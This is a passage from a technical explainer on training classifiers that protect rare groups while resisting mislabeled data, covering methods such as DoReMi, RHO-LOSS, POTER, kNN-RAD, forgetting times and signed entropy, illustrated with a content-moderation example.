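Language modeling was an early use of the idea, because some kinds of text are much harder to predict than others. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained models on a mixture of 10% Yelp reviews and 90% news, then tested them on reviews. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per word, where lower is better. A model trained only on reviews reached a perplexity of 32, while a model trained on the mixture in the ordinary way reached 43.

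CVaR over individual sentences did far worse, with a perplexity above 80 at α = 20%, because the hardest sentences were often not fluent text. Oren and colleagues instead sorted the sentences into ten topics automatically and applied CVaR to the topics. They also estimated each topic's inherent difficulty as the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it, and subtracted this baseline from the topic's loss. The simple model's loss is much higher than that of the best possible model, but if the gap is the same for every topic, it does not change which topics are worst.

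The resulting method lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict, and results on Yelp were worse.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses excess loss to decide how much text to take from each source when training a large language model. It first trains a small reference model on the default mixture. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference, treating each source as a group. The group weights, averaged over the proxy's training run, become the mixture for the large model.

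DoReMi used two 280-million-parameter models to choose weights for the 22 sources in The Pile, a public text collection. General web pages rose from 11% to 61% of the mixture, while biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher than the baseline on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks, and matched the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its perplexity was also lower on all 22 sources. Training the two small models added 8% to the computation.

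Xie and colleagues also tried each half of the excess loss alone. Favoring sources that were hard for the proxy did not produce the same gains, and neither did favoring sources that were easy for the reference. A reference and proxy with a billion parameters each gave a worse mixture than the 280-million-parameter pair, possibly because group DRO trained the larger proxy poorly.

DoReMi removes only part of the noise. Its update requires non-negative losses, so it replaces negative differences with zero for each token (a word or part of a word) before averaging. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 lower than the reference's on half of a source's tokens and 0.2 higher on the rest, the calculated excess is 0.1 even though the two models have the same average loss. The experiments also cover large sources rather than rare groups. Xie and colleagues warn that with very fine-grained groups, DRO could put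 all its weight on a few worst-case examples.

### RHO-LOSS and its successors

RHO-LOSS (reducible holdout loss selection) applies the subtraction to single examples and needs no group labels. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed it to speed up training on large, noisy datasets. It works as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on held-out data.
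2. Compute the reference model's loss on every training example once.
3. At each step, draw a large batch and subtract each example's reference loss from its current loss.
4. Train on the tenth of the batch with the largest differences.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. For an ideal Bayesian learner, training on an example would reduce the loss on the held-out data by as much as training on the held-out data would reduce the loss on the example. A wrong label is hard to predict from other data, so its reference loss is high and its excess loss is low. RHO-LOSS only approximates this rule. In a test on handwritten digits, its ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from a version that requires far more computation.

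Mindermann and colleagues trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training set, with and without random changes to 10% of the labels.

| Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Original labels | 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 87 | 85 |
| Highest loss | 90 | 28 |
| Lowest reference loss | 60 | 62 |
| RHO-LOSS | 91 | 91 |

Mislabeled images can fill the whole selection when the tail fraction is as small as the noise rate, as the collapse from 90% to 28% shows. Wang and colleagues saw no such collapse on CIFAR-10 with tail fractions of 50% or more.

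RHO-LOSS also worked on real label errors in Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs with labels taken from the web. Averaged over several network designs, it needed 18 times fewer steps than random selection. In the main comparison, it reached 72% accuracy, against 70% for random selection and 65% for selecting the examples with the highest loss. The reference model had trained on only a tenth of the data and was 62% accurate.

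*Model Steering* (2025) applies DRO directly to the loss minus a reference model's loss and proves bounds on how well the resulting model generalizes. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) removes the separate reference model by approximating the holdout loss with in-context learning, a language model's ability to use examples in its prompt. *Data Efficacy for Language Model Training* (2025) scores examples partly by how much their loss falls during training, so noisy examples tend to score low. A rare example that the model never learns would probably score low too.

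### When the reference model also fails

In the second version of the moderation example, suppose a reference model has a loss of 2.9 on the 200 mislabeled comments and 0.1 on the ordinary ones. The outcome then depends on the reference model's loss on the 50 rare harmful comments.

| Comments | Current loss | Excess, reference knows the rare group | Excess, reference does not |
|---|---|---|---|
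| Mislabeled | 3.0 | 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1 | 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1 |
| Rare harmful | 2.0 | 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 | 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |

With a reference loss of 0.4, the rare comments rank first. CVaR on the excess loss with α = 0.5% trains on those 50 comments instead of 50 mislabeled ones. The choice of α still matters, because at α = 5% the tail has the same mix of comments as under ordinary CVaR, all weighted equally. Weights proportional to the excess loss would give the rare comments 80% of the total weight.

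With a reference loss of 1.9, the rare comments are indistinguishable from the mistakes. Weights proportional to the excess now give the rare comments only 20%, and any ordinary comment with an excess above 0.1 would outrank them. The objective is also a misleading measure of progress, because a worst excess loss of 0.1 suggests that the model has almost nothing left to learn when it still misses the coded threats.

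Mindermann and colleagues observed a mild form of this failure. They kept every image from 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 but only 6% of the images from the other 80. Compared with random selection, selection by highest loss chose more images from the scarce classes, and RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer. The held-out data contained few images from these classes, so the reference model had higher losses on them. Choosing fewer of them was desirable for the paper's goal of a low average test loss, but Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the method could give rare groups less priority. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) likewise describes RHO-LOSS as giving less weight to noisy samples and outliers, since both have high reference losses.

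The first requirement for a useful reference model is therefore enough examples of the rare group. A random tenth of the moderation data would contain only about five rare comments. If the company had a million comments in the same proportions, a tenth would contain about 500 rare ones, which might be enough if those comments share a few phrases. Otherwise, the developer needs held-out data chosen to include more of the group, or a reference model that has already learned the slang from other text. Training the reference model on average loss over the same mixture is risky, because this kind of training led the ordinary CelebA model to misclassify most blond men.

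The labels must also be reliable where the group occurs. If a reference model is trained on consistent labeling mistakes, it learns them, as a separate baseline would, and training then favors the mislabeled examples. The reference model should not have memorized the examples it scores, either. When Mindermann and colleagues have no separate held-out data, they split the training set in half and score each half with a model trained on the other half.

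A developer can test a reference model on a few dozen rare comments that experts have checked and the model has not seen. If its loss on them is close to 0.4, ranking by excess loss is likely to put such comments at the top. If its loss is close to 1.9, the reference model is hardly better than the current model on these comments, and subtracting its loss would push the comments that the tail objective was meant to find down the ranking.

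## Weighting examples by their inputs and a trusted sample

Excess loss ranks examples by the losses of two models, so it does not help where both models fail. The inputs provide separate evidence because rare examples tend to resemble one another, while random labeling mistakes are scattered among similar examples with a different label. For example, a message about practice wrongly labeled "harmful" has hundreds of near neighbors labeled "harmless". A coded threat's nearest neighbors are often other coded threats, mostly labeled "harmful".

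In the second version of the moderation example, suppose the 9,750 ordinary comments and the 200 mislabeled comments are each spread evenly across 50 topics. Each topic then has 195 ordinary comments with a loss of 0.1 and 4 mislabeled ones with a loss of 3.0, for a mean loss of 0.16. If the 50 rare harmful comments share a phrase, the comments with that phrase have a mean loss of 2.0. Ranking individual comments by loss puts the mislabeled comments first, but ranking sets of similar comments by mean loss puts the rare harmful comments first.

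This advantage depends on how the developer measures similarity. Most of the methods below compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from each input. Similar inputs get similar numbers. Fifty threats that share only their intent may have very different embeddings, each close to the embeddings of harmless comments.

### Adversarial reweighting by features

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, propose a method for developers who have no group labels. They hypothesize that ordinary features and task labels are enough to find the groups that a model handles badly. Their method, ARL, trains the main model together with an adversary, which sets the weights of the examples so as to raise the main model's loss:

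min over models, max over weighting functions, of E[weight(input, label) · loss]

CVaR can raise the weight of any single example. In ARL, the weight is a function of the input and label, and a simple function gives similar examples similar weights. Such a function can raise the weight of every comment with the slang phrase, but to raise the weight of the 4 mislabeled comments in a topic based on their words, it must also raise the weight of the 195 ordinary ones.

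The weighting function needs to stay simple because its inputs include the label. A flexible function could pick out comments that mention practice and carry the label "harmful", most of which are mislabeled. A function that only adds one contribution for the words and another for the label cannot single out that combination. But a group gets no extra weight if no simple function can recognize it. Lahoti and colleagues report notable gains for the worst-off protected groups on several datasets, measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

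Consistent mistakes defeat this approach too, because the adversary can find mislabeled comments that share a phrase as easily as it finds coded threats.

### Setting aside outliers in Wasserstein DRO

Wasserstein DRO protects a model against shifts in which inputs move a limited average distance. Outliers inflate that distance. Suppose a faulty export scrambles 1% of the comments and moves their embeddings 50 units from where they belong. The clean distribution is then 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units from the recorded one. If the developer sets the limit at 0.5 to include the clean distribution, the worst case can also move every intact comment by 0.5 units, so training has to guard against shifts that will never happen.

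Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, therefore measure the distance only after setting aside the share ε of the data that would cost the most to move. In the example, an ε of 1% reduces the distance to zero. Their objective is

min over models, max over distributions Q in G with W_ε(data, Q) ≤ ρ, of the expected loss under Q

where W_ε is the new distance, ρ is the allowed shift and G is a set of plausible clean distributions, such as those with limited spread. Without G, the allowance for outliers would backfire, because the worst-case Q could put a share ε of its weight on inputs with enormous losses. To define G in practice, Nietert and colleagues first compute a rough estimate of the clean mean that outliers cannot distort much. Their bounds on the resulting error loosen as the data gain dimensions.

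The method needs a good estimate of ε. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replace this fixed share with a price. The worst-case distribution can change the weights of the examples at a price of β per unit of KL divergence, and then move their inputs at a transport cost. The developer also supplies a function h, which should be high for likely outliers. The objective becomes

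min over models, of the average of exp( max over moved inputs of [loss − h − λ · transport cost] / (λβ) )

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. If moving inputs is too expensive to be worthwhile, each example has a weight proportional to exp((loss − h)/(λβ)). This is exponential weighting with h subtracted from the loss, so the protection against outliers depends entirely on h.

When λβ is 1 and h is zero for every comment, the mislabeled comments in the moderation example get 26% of the weight, as they do under exponential weighting. If h is 3 for the mislabeled comments and zero for the rest, their share falls to 1.8%. But if the coded threats also get an h of 3 because of their unusual wording, the threats' share falls to 0.17%, which is less than under average-loss training. Wang and colleagues warn that their approach can do worse than traditional DRO if h doesn't include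 prior knowledge.

They suggest using an example's distance from the estimated clean mean as h. This can find scrambled text but would miss a mislabeled message about practice, because its text is ordinary. Nietert and colleagues' method has the same weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, its penalty form subtracts a similar distance from each loss and then averages the highest 1 − ε fraction of the results. A distant outlier gets a low result and drops out of the average, while a mislabeled comment with ordinary text keeps its high loss and stays in. Both methods therefore suit corrupted inputs better than annotation mistakes, and both can discard a rare group with unusual inputs.

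The exponential in Wang and colleagues' objective also makes training unstable. Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, tested the objective, without an h term, on handwritten digits with 25% of the labels wrong. In one setting, training diverged within the first pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.001, so they had to use 0.0001. They propose a smooth approximation that caps the weight of any example. It trained well at 0.01 and usually reached a lower value of the original objective. These results show that the cap helps optimization, but they are weaker evidence about accuracy, because a lower exponential loss on wrong labels may not give a better classifier. In a further test with 85% noise, they report that the approximation can improve predictions.

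### Gradients on a trusted sample

A small set of reliable labels gives the developer evidence about which high-loss examples to trust. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) noted in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that remedies for label noise favor examples with low losses, while remedies for imbalance favor examples with high ones.

Their solution is to let a trusted sample decide at every training step. The method compares the gradient of the loss on each training example with the gradient of the mean loss on the trusted sample:

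weight ∝ max(0, example's gradient · trusted sample's gradient)

The product is positive if a small training step on the example would also lower the loss on the trusted sample. Suppose the trusted sample contains coded threats that the model misses. Training comments that use the same slang and are labeled "harmful" then get a positive weight. A message about practice with that label can have the same loss, but it gets little or no weight because training on it tends to raise the loss on the trusted messages about practice. If the trusted sample contains no coded threats, the weight of those in the training data depends on what they happen to have in common with the trusted comments.

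### kNN-RAD: correcting labels by a neighbor vote

Another approach corrects the labels before looking for rare examples. kNN-RAD does this for RAD, a method that retrains only the last layer of an existing network. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, designed RAD for training sets without reliable group labels. RAD first trains a linear model on the network's embeddings, penalizing the parameters so heavily that the model learns only the easiest cues, such as the background in Waterbirds. The examples this model misclassifies are probably ones where the easy cue is misleading, so RAD gives them more weight when it retrains the last layer.

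Mislabeled examples look the same to RAD, because a model that has learned the background will misclassify a landbird on land if its label is "waterbird". In Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 91.2% without added noise to 19.5% when 30% of the labels are flipped. kNN-RAD adds a cleaning stage:

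1. Compute an embedding for every example.
2. Find the k examples with the closest embeddings.
3. Replace the example's label with the majority label among those neighbors.
4. Run RAD on the new labels.

If an example has 15 neighbors from its own class and annotators flip 30% of labels at random, the neighbors' majority label is wrong about 5% of the time. Using more neighbors lowers this error rate, and in the experiments the best number of neighbors, k, rose with the noise rate. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise was 86.9%.

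However, the base network behind this result had trained on clean labels. When Jo and colleagues let the noise affect all of the training, kNN-RAD's accuracy at 30% noise was 68.9%. The lower score suggests that the vote loses much of its accuracy when the network also learns from wrong labels, although Stromberg and colleagues had cited research suggesting that embeddings tolerate label noise.

A large k can also cause small groups to lose correct labels. Each of the 50 rare comments has only 49 others like it, too few for a majority when k is 99 or more. If the remaining neighbors are harmless, the vote will relabel all 50 comments as harmless.

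### POTER's weights step by step

POTER compares training examples with trusted ones instead of with their noisy neighbors. Jo and colleagues compute the weights as follows:

1. Build a reference distribution from validation examples with reliable labels and known groups. The developer chooses each group's share and gives small groups a large one.
2. Compute embeddings of the training and reference examples with a pretrained network.
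3. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move weight from the training examples to the reference examples. Moving weight costs the squared distance between embeddings.
4. Calculate a potential f for each training example, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight.
5. Convert the potentials into weights and train one model on the weighted loss.

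The weights in the last step are

weight ∝ exp(−f/τ)

where a smaller τ makes them more uneven. POTER then rescales them to give each class the same total and caps the largest ones.

As an example of the transport step, suppose 500 comments labeled "harmful" consist of 450 familiar insults and 50 coded threats, and the reference for this class is half insults and half coded threats. The transport cost per unit of weight is 0 between comments of the same kind and 1 between comments of different kinds. The insults have 90% of the training weight but only 50% of the reference weight, so 40% has to move from insults to threats. Shifting a little more training weight from threats to insults would raise the total transport cost by 1 per unit shifted, so the potential of an insult is 1 higher than that of a threat. With τ at 0.5, each threat gets exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an insult, and the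 threats' share of the weight rises from 10% to 45%.

Suppose the data also includes a message about practice wrongly labeled "harmful", and the transport cost from it to either kind of reference comment is 4. Its potential is then 4 higher than a threat's, so its weight is only about 0.03% of a threat's. The same formula raises the weight of a rare comment and nearly removes a mislabeled one, without using the loss of either.

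Using only the distance to the nearest reference comment would also reject the practice message, but it would give insults and threats equal weight, because both have a reference comment at distance zero. Jo and colleagues tested such a distance-based version on Waterbirds without added noise, and its worst-group accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% for POTER.

Restricting the transport to one class at a time prevents misleading matches. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on water can have close embeddings because their backgrounds are similar. If the transport could cross classes, ordinary waterbirds on water could match the rare landbirds on water in the reference and get a large weight. The restriction also helps expose wrong labels, because a landbird labeled "waterbird" can match only reference waterbirds.

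These weights are quick to compute. Once the embeddings were available, the transport step took less than five seconds on CelebA's 162,770 training images. However, Jo and colleagues prove results only about how the weights are constructed, and do not bound the error of a classifier trained with them.

### Random noise and noise in the minority groups

Jo and colleagues compared POTER with kNN-RAD on the same random label flips they used to test group DRO and AFR. In a second test, all the wrong labels were in the minority groups: waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA. The errors would be similar in a moderation dataset whose annotators often miss coded threats.

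| Worst-group accuracy (%) | kNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 10% random flips | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| Waterbirds, 30% random flips | 68.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA, 30% random flips | 70.2 | 78.2 |
| CivilComments, 30% random flips | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Waterbirds, 30% of minority labels | 72.6 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds, 60% of minority labels | 7.5 | 78.3 |
| CelebA, 60% of minority labels | 63.7 | 84.8 |

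Under random flips on the image datasets, both methods lose less worst-group accuracy than group DRO and AFR do. POTER clearly outperforms kNN-RAD on these datasets, but not on CivilComments. An older method, END, comes close to POTER at high noise rates. It chooses examples by how uncertain a model's predictions are rather than by whether they are wrong. With 30% noise, END scores 81.8% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA, according to figures that Jo and colleagues take from the original END study. However, it requires two full training runs and reaches only 82.8% on Waterbirds without added noise.

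kNN-RAD's 7.5% is the most striking result. Waterbirds has 240 minority images in a training set of 4,795, so flipping 60% of their labels makes only 3% of all labels wrong. But most labels within the minority groups are then wrong, so a vote among neighbors spreads the errors. If an image has 15 neighbors from its own group and 60% of that group's labels are wrong, the vote is wrong about 79% of the time, and using more neighbors raises that rate.

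Accuracy had already fallen to 52.9% at 40% noise, when most minority labels were still right. The group sizes probably explain this. The 56 waterbirds on land share their background with 3,498 landbirds, so some of their nearest neighbors are likely to be landbirds with correct labels. If these landbirds make up a fifth of the neighbors, and 40% of the others are mislabeled, 52% of the votes are for "landbird".

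POTER changes the weights of examples but doesn't correct their labels. At 60% noise, about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land keep the right label, and these get a large weight because they resemble the trusted waterbirds on land. The other 34 are labeled "landbird", and POTER compares them with trusted landbirds on water, which differ from them in both bird and background. The training set no longer contains enough information to show which labels in the group are right, so that information has to come from the trusted sample.

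### What the trusted sample has to contain

POTER needs a validation set with clean labels that represents every group. Jo and colleagues varied this set on Waterbirds, leaving the training labels as they were:

| Reference set | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 599 minority images, clean labels | 90.9 |
| A random tenth of them | 89.8 |
| All 599, with 30% of labels flipped | 82.5 |
| Whole validation set, no group labels | 89.3 |

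A reference set of about 60 images therefore worked almost as well as the full set. The method also tolerated many wrong reference labels. At 30% noise, about 60% of the reference images labeled "waterbird" showed landbirds.

The last row is less encouraging than it looks because the Waterbirds validation set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water, which gives the minority groups a large share even without group labels. A random sample of moderation data would not contain a large share of coded threats, so the company would have to search for them and would need to know roughly what to look for.

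The trusted sample in these tests also had an unusually large number of rare examples. The validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A developer could simply retrain the last layer on that many clean examples, but the noise comparisons do not include this baseline. POTER also used the validation set to choose its settings, including how uneven to make the weights, so even the version with 60 reference images may have depended on more than 60 trusted examples.

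Choosing the reference is another difficulty. Jo and colleagues built it from minority images alone when the noise was in the minority groups, and from equal numbers of minority and majority images in each class when labels were flipped at random. A developer who does not know how the errors are distributed would not know which reference to use.

Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when the validation set lacks a group. If it has no coded threats, for example, those in the training set will probably match it poorly. The formula would then give them high potentials and low weights, just like mislabeled comments. CVaR can at least raise the weight of a group that nobody has thought of, whereas POTER could give such a group less weight than average-loss training does.

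## Telling rare examples from mislabeled ones

POTER can protect a rare group only if the developer already has checked examples of it. Without them, the developer can study how the model's prediction on each high-loss example changes during training, or when the training data change. The developer can use these measures as a diagnostic test on the examples with the highest losses. In the second version of the moderation example, these are the 250 comments with losses of 2.0 or more, of which 200 are mislabeled and 50 are rare harmful comments.

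A single loss value cannot distinguish a rare comment from a mislabeled one, because either can have the higher loss. The loss may be high because the model has learned from similar comments that the label is wrong, or because it has seen too few similar comments to learn that the label is right.

### Memorization scores

The most direct test is to leave an example out of training and see whether the model can still predict its label. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorization score of an example as

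P(a model trained with it predicts its label) − P(a model trained without it predicts its label)

If a message about practice is wrongly labeled "harmful", it gets a high score because nothing else in the data supports that label. A coded threat whose phrase appears nowhere else also gets a high score, so the score cannot separate mislabeled examples from rare ones.

Feldman argues that an accurate model has to memorize both kinds. His theory treats the data as a mixture of many groups, some so distinct that a model cannot predict their labels until it has seen an example. Nobody knows the groups' true shares in advance. If a group appears exactly once among n training examples, its expected share of future data is

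E[q² · (1 − q)^(n−1)] / E[q · (1 − q)^(n−1)]

where q is a group's true share and E averages over the shares that groups can have. Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples and 50,000 groups under a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a share proportional to 1/i. The expected share is about 0.47/n, so a group seen once will supply about half an example, on average, in the next dataset of the same size. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. A two-class model that guesses at random on those groups has an error rate 4 percentage points above the lowest achievable, which is 8.5%.

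Some groups that appear once in the training data are so rare that they will probably never appear again, so memorizing their examples is useless. But a single example is not enough to tell how common its group is or whether its label is correct. A training method that ignores every isolated example as noise therefore also loses the useful ones.

Even when some labels are wrong, memorizing an isolated example still reduces the expected error if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other label. The benefit is proportional to the margin between the probabilities of the recorded label and the next most likely one. Suppose annotators flip 2% of labels at random and 5% of isolated comments are harmful. An isolated comment labeled "harmful" then has a 72% chance of being harmful and a 28% chance of being harmless, so the margin is 0.44. If only 1% of isolated comments are harmful,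 the chance that the label is right falls to 33%, and memorizing it increases the expected number of errors. A company might still want its model to memorize the label if a missed threat does much more harm than a false alarm.

In a large group, a model can learn the right label from the other examples, so memorizing a mislabeled one is unnecessary and can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

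Feldman and Zhang, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), tested the theory by training 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100, so each image was in some training sets and missing from others. The memorization score was above 0.25 for 18,099 of the 50,000 training images, and the images with high scores were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

They also measured whether each memorized image helped the networks classify similar test images. They found 964 training images that each raised the chance of a correct prediction on at least one test image by 15 percentage points or more. Removing all 964 lowered test accuracy by 2.5 points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images.

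This influence on other examples could help separate rare examples from mistakes, because a correctly labeled threat should improve predictions on similar threats. But the test set must contain such threats with the right labels. If the same annotators label both sets, a repeated mistake in training will also appear to improve predictions on the test set. The method also takes a lot of computation. A shortcut that retrained only the last layer found 38 memorized images instead of 18,099, because memorized images were already close to others with the same recorded label in the embedding space.

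The same effect may help explain why kNN-RAD did worse when its base network had trained on wrong labels, since a mislabeled example's nearest neighbors may then share its wrong label.

### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, propose a much cheaper test:

1. Split the training data at random into halves A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it predicts every recorded label in A.
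3. Continue training the same network on B alone.
4. After each epoch, check which recorded labels in A the network still predicts.

An example's forgetting time is the epoch from which the network never again predicts its recorded label. Its learning time is the epoch in step 2 from which the network always predicts that label. The developer can get forgetting times for B by repeating the procedure with the halves swapped.

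If half A contains a message about practice mislabeled "harmful" and half B contains many similar messages labeled "harmless", training on B quickly pulls the model's prediction for that message back to "harmless". If half A contains an isolated coded threat, nothing in B resembles it, so the model's prediction for it changes more slowly. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many more parameters than examples. With high probability, at some point during training on B, the model has forgotten the mislabeled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. If training on B continues indefinitely, the model forgets both.

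Complex examples come from a group that has plenty of data but a pattern that is hard to learn. The network learns them late, but B contains more of them, so it hardly forgets them at all. In artificial data, the combinations were as follows:

| Kind of example | Learned | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled | Late | Quickly |
| Rare | Late | Slowly |
| Complex | Late | Hardly ever |

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels flipped at random, forgetting time identified mislabeled images with an AUC of 0.94. Maini and colleagues compare this with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the training on half A, but their full results include another such measure, the network's confidence in the recorded label summed over epochs, which scored 0.947. On CIFAR-100, forgetting time scored 0.865, while counting the epochs in which the network predicted the recorded label during the training on A scored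 0.899. Combining the learning and forgetting ranks raised the AUC to 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on CIFAR-100. The argument for using forgetting time therefore rests more on its ability to spare rare examples than on finding more mislabeled ones.

AUC is a poor measure of how well a detector tells rare examples from mislabeled ones, because it compares mislabeled examples with all correctly labeled ones, and most of those are easy. Suppose a detector ranked 200 mislabeled comments as more suspicious than all 9,750 ordinary ones, but ranked 50 rare, correctly labeled comments as more suspicious still. Its AUC would be 0.995, even though deleting the most suspicious comments first would remove every rare comment before any mislabeled one.

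Maini and colleagues tested rarity separately. They grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger classes of five subclasses each, and cut the subclasses to about 500, 250, 125, 62 and 31 images. The network learned images from small subclasses later, but forgetting time barely correlated with subclass size. Unlike late learning, then, quick forgetting is not a sign of rarity. Even the smallest subclass had about 15 images in each half of the data, so the test does not cover isolated examples.

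Maini and colleagues also removed images from CIFAR-10 and retrained the network. When some labels were wrong, removing the images that the network had forgotten soonest improved test accuracy. Even with the original labels, removing these images lowered accuracy less than removing random ones. On noisy data, removing the images learned last did little better than random removal, and accuracy fell well below the random baseline as more were removed. They infer that the late-learned images include rare ones that the model needs. Because they measured accuracy on the whole test set, the results do not show whether removing quickly forgotten images harmed any small group.

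Another of their experiments suggests that it could. A network trained to tell horses from airplanes soon forgot horses against blue backgrounds and airplanes against green ones. These images were labeled correctly, but the network had relied on the background, and most pictures in half B supported that shortcut. The minority groups in Waterbirds are similar. A coded threat written in ordinary, friendly words could also be forgotten, since half B would contain many harmless comments with the same words.

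The learning rate also matters, because a network trained on B at a very low rate barely changes and forgets almost nothing, while one trained at too high a rate may forget nearly everything. At reasonable rates, forgetting times had a correlation of about 0.8 between runs with different random seeds, compared with just over 0.5 for learning times.

### Signals from the course of training

Other methods need only one training run because they use the model's predictions during training. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes several early ones. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events, in which a model stops predicting a label it had predicted before. This count did badly in Maini and colleagues' comparison, with AUCs of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, probably because networks often learn mislabeled examples so late that they have little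 time to forget them.

Dataset cartography, from Swayamdipta and colleagues in 2020, maps the training examples by the average probability of the recorded label and how much that probability varies between epochs. Mistakes tend to collect in the region where the probability stays low, but so can rare examples. The area under the margin (AUM), which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses the model's logits:

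margin = logit of the recorded label − highest logit of any other label

Averaging the margin over epochs gives the AUM. A low value means that the model kept preferring another label.

Jia and colleagues replaced such formulas with a trained detector. They flipped labels in CIFAR-100, tracked the probability a network gave each image's recorded label at every epoch, and trained a second network to recognize the curves of the flipped images. The detector then worked on other datasets without retraining. But it was trained to recognize synthetic flips, and a rare example's curve may look much like a mislabeled one's.

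Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, combine two signals. One is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. The other is whether the predicted class matches the recorded label. At each epoch, they calculate

signed entropy = ± ( −Σ over classes of p · log(p) )

with a plus sign if the prediction matches the label and a minus sign if it does not. The signed entropy integral (SEI) is the sum over all epochs. An image that is hard but correctly labeled may start with negative values and turn positive once the model learns it, while a mislabeled image usually stays negative.

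They tested SEI on photographs of skin lesions and retinas and on microscope images of prostate tissue. In the harder of two tests with synthetic noise, they picked images at random and gave them wrong labels that an ordinary classifier tends to confuse with the right ones. The F1 score combines the share of mislabeled images a method finds with the share of its flagged images that are actually mislabeled.

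| F1 at 10% noise (%) | Skin | Retina | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy without the sign | 35.3 | 42.9 | 51.8 |
| Signed entropy, last epoch only | 35.7 | 39.2 | 41.7 |
| AUM | 43.0 | 41.4 | 61.3 |
| SEI | 47.8 | 46.6 | 73.2 |

Using measurements from throughout training worked clearly better than using a single one from the end. But if precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 47.8% means that more than half the flagged images have correct labels. If many of those are rare, deleting them would be harmful. F1 does not distinguish between rare and ordinary images that are wrongly flagged.

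In the moderation example, AUM and SEI would rank the comments differently. With the current predictions, the margin is −2.9 for a mislabeled comment and −1.9 for a rare one, so AUM ranks the mislabeled comment as more suspicious. The signed entropy is −0.20 for the mislabeled comment and −0.40 for the rare one, because entropy is low when the model is confident, even if its prediction contradicts the label. If these predictions lasted throughout training, SEI would flag the rare comments first. It would leave them unflagged only if the model learned them early enough for later positive values to offset the negative ones.

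Each method also needs a cutoff. Li and colleagues assign one training image in K + 1 to an invented extra class, where K is the number of real classes, and use the average SEI of those images as the threshold. In a two-class task, this replaces the labels of a third of the dataset during the diagnostic run, including those of about 17 of the 50 rare comments. A developer would need several runs, each relabeling a different selection, to score every comment properly. Tuning the detector is also difficult because the only validation data available usually have the same kind of noise as the training data, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025).

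### Clustered mistakes, tiny groups and disputed labels

Most published tests of these signals use random label flips. Maini and colleagues, for example, flipped 10% of labels to a random wrong class. Even the confusion-based noise in the medical tests fell on randomly chosen images. These signals work best when the mistakes are scattered among correctly labeled examples, as they are with random flips at moderate rates.

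Some tests use real labeling mistakes. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, Li and colleagues compared labels derived from written reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. SEI reached an F1 of 83.6%, against 80.3% for AUM. On CIFAR-100N, in which people relabeled the images of CIFAR-100, SEI scored 81.4% and AUM 74.5%. These results are encouraging, but they are averages over each dataset and do not show what happens when errors dominate a small group.

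Suppose 50 harmless comments share a slang phrase, and annotators label them all harmful. About 25 fall into each half of the data. Training on half B then reinforces the wrong label learned from half A, so the network is unlikely to forget it. During an ordinary run, the model learns the phrase as it would learn any small group, and both AUM and SEI then rise. Wang and colleagues' idea that mislabeled examples have erratic losses fails here too, since the losses on all 50 comments behave alike.

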